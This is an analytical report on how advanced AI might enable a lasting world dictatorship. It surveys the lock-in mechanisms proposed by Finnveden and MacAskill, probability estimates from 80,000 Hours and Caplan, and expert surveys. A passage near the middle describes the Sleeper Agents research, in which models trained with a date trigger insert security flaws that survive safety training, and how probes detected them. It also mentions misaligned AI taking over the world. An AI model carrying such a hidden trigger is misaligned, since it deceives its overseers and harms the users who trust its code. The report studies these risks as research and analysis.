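A founder who wants his wishes to outlast him has to leave them in writing, and later generations have to interpret them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders could store a mind as well as a text. They could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI system until it understood what they wanted, or perhaps one day make digital copies of their own brains. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask it.

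In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a ruler might use AI to preserve a regime. The ruler would write a constitution and align an AI system to enforce it. He would give that system command of the army and police, or build military and police robots that obeyed the constitution and referred unclear cases to the system. He would store copies of the system's weights in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original version to check that the working versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

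An AI system's weights are easy to store accurately. Computers can keep several copies of a file and repair any copy that differs from the others, and more efficient codes can make errors extremely rare with few extra resources. But the system's goals could still change once it started working, because it would have to learn about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting systems to a tested state as often as possible, having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more, and putting important decisions to a vote.

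### Majority votes and shared flaws

Suppose that 11 copies of an AI system judge a question separately, and that each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies are. If their errors are independent, the chance is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. The first term is 462 × 0.01^6 × 0.99^5, and the others add very little. The total is about 4 in 10 billion.

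The copies would also have the same design and training, and perhaps the same mistaken belief. The last column of the table adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the question triggers a flaw that makes every copy wrong.

| Copies that vote | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
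| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.1% |

With 11 copies, the shared flaw makes a wrong decision more than two million times as likely. Adding copies does not help, for the same reason that adding leaders to a coalition gives little extra safety if one political movement can win over all of them.

The difference matters more over long periods. If an institution put a million questions a year to 21 copies with independent errors, the chance of one or more wrong majorities in a million years would be about 3 in 100,000. If the copies had the shared flaw, the institution would make about a thousand wrong decisions every year. Most might be harmless, but the institution could not find the dangerous ones by counting votes.

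Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes among the AI copies only to counter drift that is effectively random. For systematic errors, they suggest giving the copies the same evidence in different orders, letting them question one another, and examining their internal computations. If some argument reliably changed the goals of every system that encountered it, the institution could train a weak AI system to recognise the argument and keep it from reaching the others. AI systems of several different designs would share fewer flaws, but they might disagree about what the constitution meant.

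### Disasters and rebels

Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy an institution that stored everything it needed on every continent. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same in every century, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 37%. They expect an AI civilisation to be much hardier, because the largest eruptions and most asteroid impacts threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, while machines could run on nuclear power. If the risk fell a hundredfold, the chance of lasting a million years would rise to 99%. However, the institution would no longer govern anyone if a disaster killed all the people and left the machines running.

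At the extreme, the institution could assign an AI guard to every person to prevent rebellion. In 2022, renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, guarding 8.2 billion people around the clock would cost about $720 trillion a year, six times the world's output in 2025. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about $7 trillion a year, or 6% of 2025 world output, and an economy with AGI might be much larger.

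Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely. It would mainly have to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could probably ignore what they said, since its machines would not join a revolt. A regime could therefore last for a very long time with little of the local control that is expensive in poor countries. Daily life could then be about as free as under Bostrom's "subtle enforcer".

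Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity. If one institution ran everything, a single successful hack might do damage worldwide, not just in some countries as it would in a divided world. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than the institution when they first met, though that meeting is probably billions of years away.

### Gaining permanence in stages

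A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can at first make it very likely only that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly from one stage to the next. If each stage carries a 10% risk, the chance of completing ten stages, or 10,230 years, is 35%. The chance of completing 20 is 12%, and the regime is certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81%. Better technology might reduce the risk this fast, but nobody has seen a government do it.

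### Rulers who do not die and subjects who do not object

MacAskill argues that AI could solve the succession problem for a regime by removing the need for a successor. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI system that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine developed with the help of AI might also stop human rulers from ageing. Rulers who would not die of old age would have a stronger selfish reason to entrench themselves, because they would enjoy the benefits for much longer.

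A ruler who never died could still change his mind, much as Mao's successors changed course after his death. MacAskill thinks a ruler might prevent this by editing his own mind. People who could do so precisely might choose to make their faith in a religion or party unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty. If a ruler did this, neither evidence nor regret could later change his mind.

MacAskill also expects that most new beings after AGI will be AI systems, and that their makers will choose these systems' preferences. With enough knowledge of biology, parents or governments might choose children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supported him, and he would not need to watch people he knew would never rebel. MacAskill therefore points out that a global dictatorship need not be totalitarian, though it would still be authoritarian.

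In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan says that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A government that could design its subjects could make them willing servants without terror. But it could not design the billions of people already alive, so it would have to control them by other means for at least a generation.

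### Several permanent powers

The technology that made one regime permanent could also preserve many. MacAskill considers a world in which holding territory stays much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this kind of advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage once people had invented every important technology, no later invention would take it away, and countries would keep whatever territory they held at that point.

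Fixed borders could permanently prevent a single world system, while making each country's government harder to remove. If three quarters of the world's people lived in autocracies when the borders became fixed, those autocracies could use AI to enforce their constitutions at home without fear of invasion. MacAskill adds that countries could sign AI-enforced treaties if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would comply.

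A lasting defensive advantage would protect small countries if it appeared before anyone had conquered the world. If it appeared afterwards, it would protect the conqueror from outside attack, though rebels who took a well-defended region might also be able to keep it. MacAskill thinks star systems might be very easy to defend, in which case the first groups to settle them could hold them indefinitely.

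### Whether AI systems would stay faithful

Finnveden and colleagues are less confident that AI would keep its goals than that data would survive. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and rules of thumb, which experience gradually changes. If AI systems have similar values, learning might change them too. A goal can also become unclear even if the AI system stays the same. For example, a constitution might require obedience to the founder, who then makes two digital copies of himself that give opposite orders. An AI system could obey either copy and believe that it was being faithful to the constitution.

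As a last resort, they suggest, an institution that feared such cases could stop the world from changing. It could ban philosophy that might raise awkward questions, and even halt technological progress. They think this would make it quite easy to avoid changes in values, and that it could work for millions of years on Earth. A regime that halted technology too early would be unable to leave the planet before the sun made it uninhabitable, but that is more than a billion years away. If careful reflection eventually leads everyone to similar moral conclusions, though, even a tyranny might become something its founder would have hated if it allowed philosophy and kept reflecting.

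The assumption that AI can be aligned is more doubtful in the near term. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved the alignment problem, and it remains unsolved. They argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods if it banned competing systems. The institution might also accept AI whose values were only close to its own, since the alternative would be many generations of human successors with more varied values.

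This reply works best if the institution becomes dominant before it has to trust AI more capable than humans. A state that took over the world through an intelligence explosion would already depend on superintelligent systems. If those systems had goals of their own, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would end up ruling the world. This failure of alignment would prevent a lasting human dictatorship, but it would not make people any freer.

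Testing might also miss a disloyal system. Finnveden and colleagues note that a system could behave well in every test and misbehave only when it received an input that the testers could not produce. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic detected it by measuring the models' internal activity. But they knew what kind of flaw to look for because their colleagues had put it there. A world ruler would have to find flaws that an enemy, or one of his own engineers, had tried to hide.

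### Quarrels among rulers and mistakes without rivals

Before AI could enforce a constitution, the rulers would have to agree on its terms. Three months after Stalin died, other Soviet leaders arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, and later had him shot. If a small group ruled through AI, its members would have similar reasons to fear whichever of them could change the system's instructions. Even a government made up of copies of one man might split. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind could conflict because each would care about its own happiness.

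They also think AI could help rivals settle their differences. People who did not trust one another could jointly design a system to pursue a compromise, then give it the power to enforce that compromise on all of them. Once running, the system would make a ruling group more stable. Until then, the member who expected to lose most from the bargain would have a reason to strike first, and the winner of that fight might be just as authoritarian as the original group.

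A world regime would also have no neighbours to learn from, whereas China's leaders could study the Soviet collapse and try to avoid repeating it. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make mistakes rarer by forecasting their effects. He also says a dictator could avoid hearing opposing arguments, which would make him less likely to correct his moral errors.

Terrible mistakes do not necessarily bring down a regime. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and his party still rules China. A world regime with automated farms and soldiers would depend even less on its subjects' welfare. The mistakes most likely to end it would be technical ones, such as a security flaw in software that all its robots shared.

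Another of Caplan's readers thought a world despot would be weaker without rivals, because he would have no foreign enemy to blame for hardship or to justify emergency powers. He might invent an enemy at home instead, as Stalin did with supposed saboteurs. He also might not need an excuse if his soldiers and officials were machines.

### Whether anyone can predict the distant future

Some critics doubt that anything people do now, short of causing extinction, will have predictable effects over very long periods, because they expect later events to "wash out" those effects. History gives this view some support, since nearly every past empire that was meant to last forever has ended. Robin Hanson has described a future in which competition between space colonists produces great variety, which would make it hard for any one set of values to survive unchanged.

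MacAskill replies that a long period of change need not continue. He compares society to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot. He argues that societies have kept changing because rulers died, could not control what the next generation believed, and faced new inventions and foreign rivals. If technology removed these causes, past instability would be a poor guide to the future. The comparison assumes that society has stable states to settle into, which is part of what the critics doubt.

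Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect some kind of stability eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand. The calculation doesn't show which state it will be, and a democracy that protected itself against coups could be as stable as a dictatorship.

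MacAskill thinks the American constitution might turn out to be an early example of such long-lasting influence. Its liberal values have remained recognisable for about 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built those values into institutions that AI enforced, its founders would have influenced the very distant future without knowing anything about AI.

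## How likely people have judged it to be

Few people have estimated the chance of a lasting world tyranny. The published estimates range from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 20, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different outcomes. None of the estimates is for exactly the outcome this report covers, in which advanced AI leads to one authoritarian power with effective control everywhere, whether or not it lasts.

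### The 80,000 Hours calculation

In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. He means a totalitarian regime that dominates all or much of the world and lasts for many millennia, or forever. He bases the estimate on three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a ruler to entrench himself in this way, a 25% chance that a leader or group tries, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

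The article first gave a chance of about 1 in 30,000, and that figure still appears in online discussions. 80,000 Hours revised the article after readers commented on it. The table compares the numbers from the two versions with a third set, chosen only for illustration.

| Version | First step | Second step | Third step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.003% |
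| Revised | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.31% |
| Illustration | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |

The revised version changed the steps as well as the numbers. In the first version, the 10% was the chance that someone invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive advantage. The 3% was the chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the state that invents it first becomes totalitarian. The 1% was the chance that this state can then entrench its rule forever. The revised version moves the decisive advantage to the last step, and its "leader or group" could include the executives of a company.

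The 0.3% figure therefore means different things in the two versions. In the first, it was the product of the first two steps, which gave the chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power, however long it lasted. In the revised version, the regime must also last. The older figure is closer to the chance of a world tyranny, whether or not it becomes permanent. The revised version gives no figure for that, because its last step combines gaining the advantage with keeping it.

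The illustrative numbers give a result more than 300 times as high as the first version's, though a reasonable person could hold either set of views. Small disagreements also compound. If each of the three revised guesses could be three times too high or too low, their product could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 8%. The revision raised the estimate about a hundredfold, which suggests how little evidence there is to support the numbers.

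People who are unsure which set of numbers to believe should average the resulting probabilities, weighting each by how plausible they find it, rather than take the geometric mean. Someone who found the first version and the illustration equally plausible should give a chance of about 0.5%, the average of 0.003% and 1%. The lower figure hardly affects this average, so even a small chance that the pessimists are right can account for most of the risk.

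80,000 Hours chose a low figure for the last step partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, doubts that every other country would resist. He points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela and North Korea do to some extent now. This is a stronger reason to expect autocracies to survive than to expect a single world regime, since allies remain separate powers and may turn on one another once they have won.

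Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. He gives a higher chance, perhaps more than 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a significant part of it and cause enormous suffering. He guesses that autocracies now produce 20% to 25% of world output, and says a naive extrapolation would give a coalition of them a similar share of the future. This would be terrible, but the other 75% or more would be outside their control.

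### Caplan's estimate

In his 2008 chapter, which 80,000 Hours quotes, Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. If the risk were spread evenly, this would be about 0.5% per century, close to the revised figure from 80,000 Hours. The agreement may be a coincidence. Anyone who expects superintelligence within decades would put much more of the risk in this century than in later ones. Caplan also counts any regime that lasts a thousand years, while Clare has in mind one that might never end.

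Caplan also said how his estimate would change in particular circumstances.

| Circumstance | Chance of a lasting world totalitarian government |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
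| The same screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

Political unification affects his estimate far more than anything else in the table. It makes the outcome 250 times as likely as it would be if the number of countries did not fall, which fits his view that world government is the main danger. The figures also imply that he gave unification at most a 20% chance, because a 20% chance of unification and a 25% chance of the outcome if it happened would already account for his whole 5%.

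None of these circumstances involves AI, so readers who think AI makes it easier for one country to conquer the others, or for a world government to stay in power, would have to adjust Caplan's numbers themselves.

### Steps that depend on one another

The steps in the 80,000 Hours calculation, like the conditions of the claim itself, depend on one another, so each guess has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The article's 5% does this correctly, since it is the chance of success "assuming it's possible and they try". Readers who substitute their own guesses can easily forget this condition and estimate each step for the world as it is now.

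This matters most when a common cause makes several steps more likely. A very fast intelligence explosion could make permanent rule possible, tempt a leader to try for it before rivals caught up, and make the attempt harder to resist. Suppose such an explosion has a 25% chance of happening and makes each step seven times as likely. The numbers in the next table are invented, but the averages for the three steps match 80,000 Hours' revised guesses.

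| Step | Fast explosion (25% chance) | No fast explosion (75% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule becomes possible | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Someone attempts it | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| The attempt succeeds | 14% | 2% | 5% |
| All three | 6.9% | 0.02% | 1.7% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.31%, but the true chance in this example is 1.7%, more than five times as high. Nearly all of that 1.7% comes from the world with a fast explosion. If permanent rule has become possible, a fast explosion has probably happened, so the second number in the calculation should be 52%, not 25%. For the same reason, the third should be about 13%.

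Some evidence suggests that experts expect the pace of AI progress to affect several dangers at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts made forecasts for both slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

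Experts in the same survey forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit now classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same, but gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress was rapid, at least two of the eight would join China and Russia, and a 5% chance that at least three would. This forecast concerns the authoritarian condition, since such a change would make a dominant country more likely to be a dictatorship, but it doesn't cover whether any country will become dominant.

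A common cause can also make one outcome more likely and another less likely. A fast intelligence explosion would leave developers less time to work on alignment, so humans might lose control of AI before any of them could use it to rule the world.

### Routes that a calculation leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps gives the chance of reaching an outcome by one kind of path, but several paths may lead to the same outcome. 80,000 Hours lists four routes to stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian government could use AI to dominate everyone else, strong international institutions could drift into tyranny, someone could use AI to overthrow a democracy or capture a global institution, or a government could entrench itself permanently in one large country. Its calculation covers all four by multiplying a single set of probabilities.

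The last route does not fit that product well, because the third step requires a decisive advantage over foreign rivals. A government that entrenched itself at home would not need one, and could buy, copy or steal the technology. Yet the article suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Including this route properly would raise the estimated chance of stable totalitarianism, but not of a single world system.

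Other routes are easy to overlook. A coalition of democracies might rule the rest of the world without giving it a vote, or a supplier of military AI might build secret loyalties into several countries' systems. If no two routes can happen together, their probabilities add up. Four routes with a 0.3% chance each total 1.2%, and an overlooked fifth with a 1% chance would raise the total to 2.2%.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. Someone who divides a route into ten steps and gives each a 60% chance gets a total of 0.6%. People are often reluctant to give any step a 95% chance, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. But a detailed story of how a dictator takes over can seem more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

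### What surveys of experts measure

Surveys find much higher numbers than these calculations because they ask about broader dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

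One of the risks was "power centralization", which the experts on average gave an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%). The chance fell to 11% if they took practical and cost-effective measures. When everyone chose the three risks that worried them most over those five years, 23.5% included this one, more than any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

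The 18% chance within five years and the 0.3% chance within a century measure largely different things. The experts behind the 18% figure read a definition of the risk as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, or reached a similar level in another area, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An expert who expected a few AI companies to cause losses of $100 billion could therefore give a high number without expecting any government to fall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to a hundred million deaths.

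The sample may also have over-represented worried people. Some participants volunteered, and participants estimated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

The largest survey to ask about authoritarian uses of AI measures concern, not probability. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports its newest edition, which surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in December 2024. About 10% of those invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Between 69% and 72% of respondents thought authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next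 thirty years, a range Portfolio gives for a group of scenarios that also includes worsening inequality and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

In the previous edition, from 2023, 73% of the 2,778 respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian control, according to America's New Majority Project's *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*. The difference between the editions is too small to show a trend. High ratings were also common in 2023, when each of the eleven scenarios received one of the top two ratings from at least a third of respondents, as AI Impacts reported.

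The scenario in that edition, as quoted by TIME (2024), was that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population". This describes many rulers, each controlling his own country. A researcher who was certain that dozens of dictators would do this, but that none would ever rule the world, would still have good reason to choose "extreme concern". The answers are therefore evidence about authoritarian rule and surveillance, but they contain almost no information about whether the world will come under one power.

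In the newest edition of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, up from 5% in 2023. This is not an estimate of world tyranny, though people might mistake it for one. Most of the scenarios that come to mind involve AI systems beyond human control. Respondents might or might not have counted a permanent human dictatorship, in which one person would keep power but most people would lose all of it.

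A survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, bears more directly on whether a single system would cover the world. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. More than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented, which makes a world government by agreement look unlikely by that date. Even the 46% expected a few actors rather than a single winner. These could be the United States, China and several companies, and each might be strong enough to stop the others from ruling the world.
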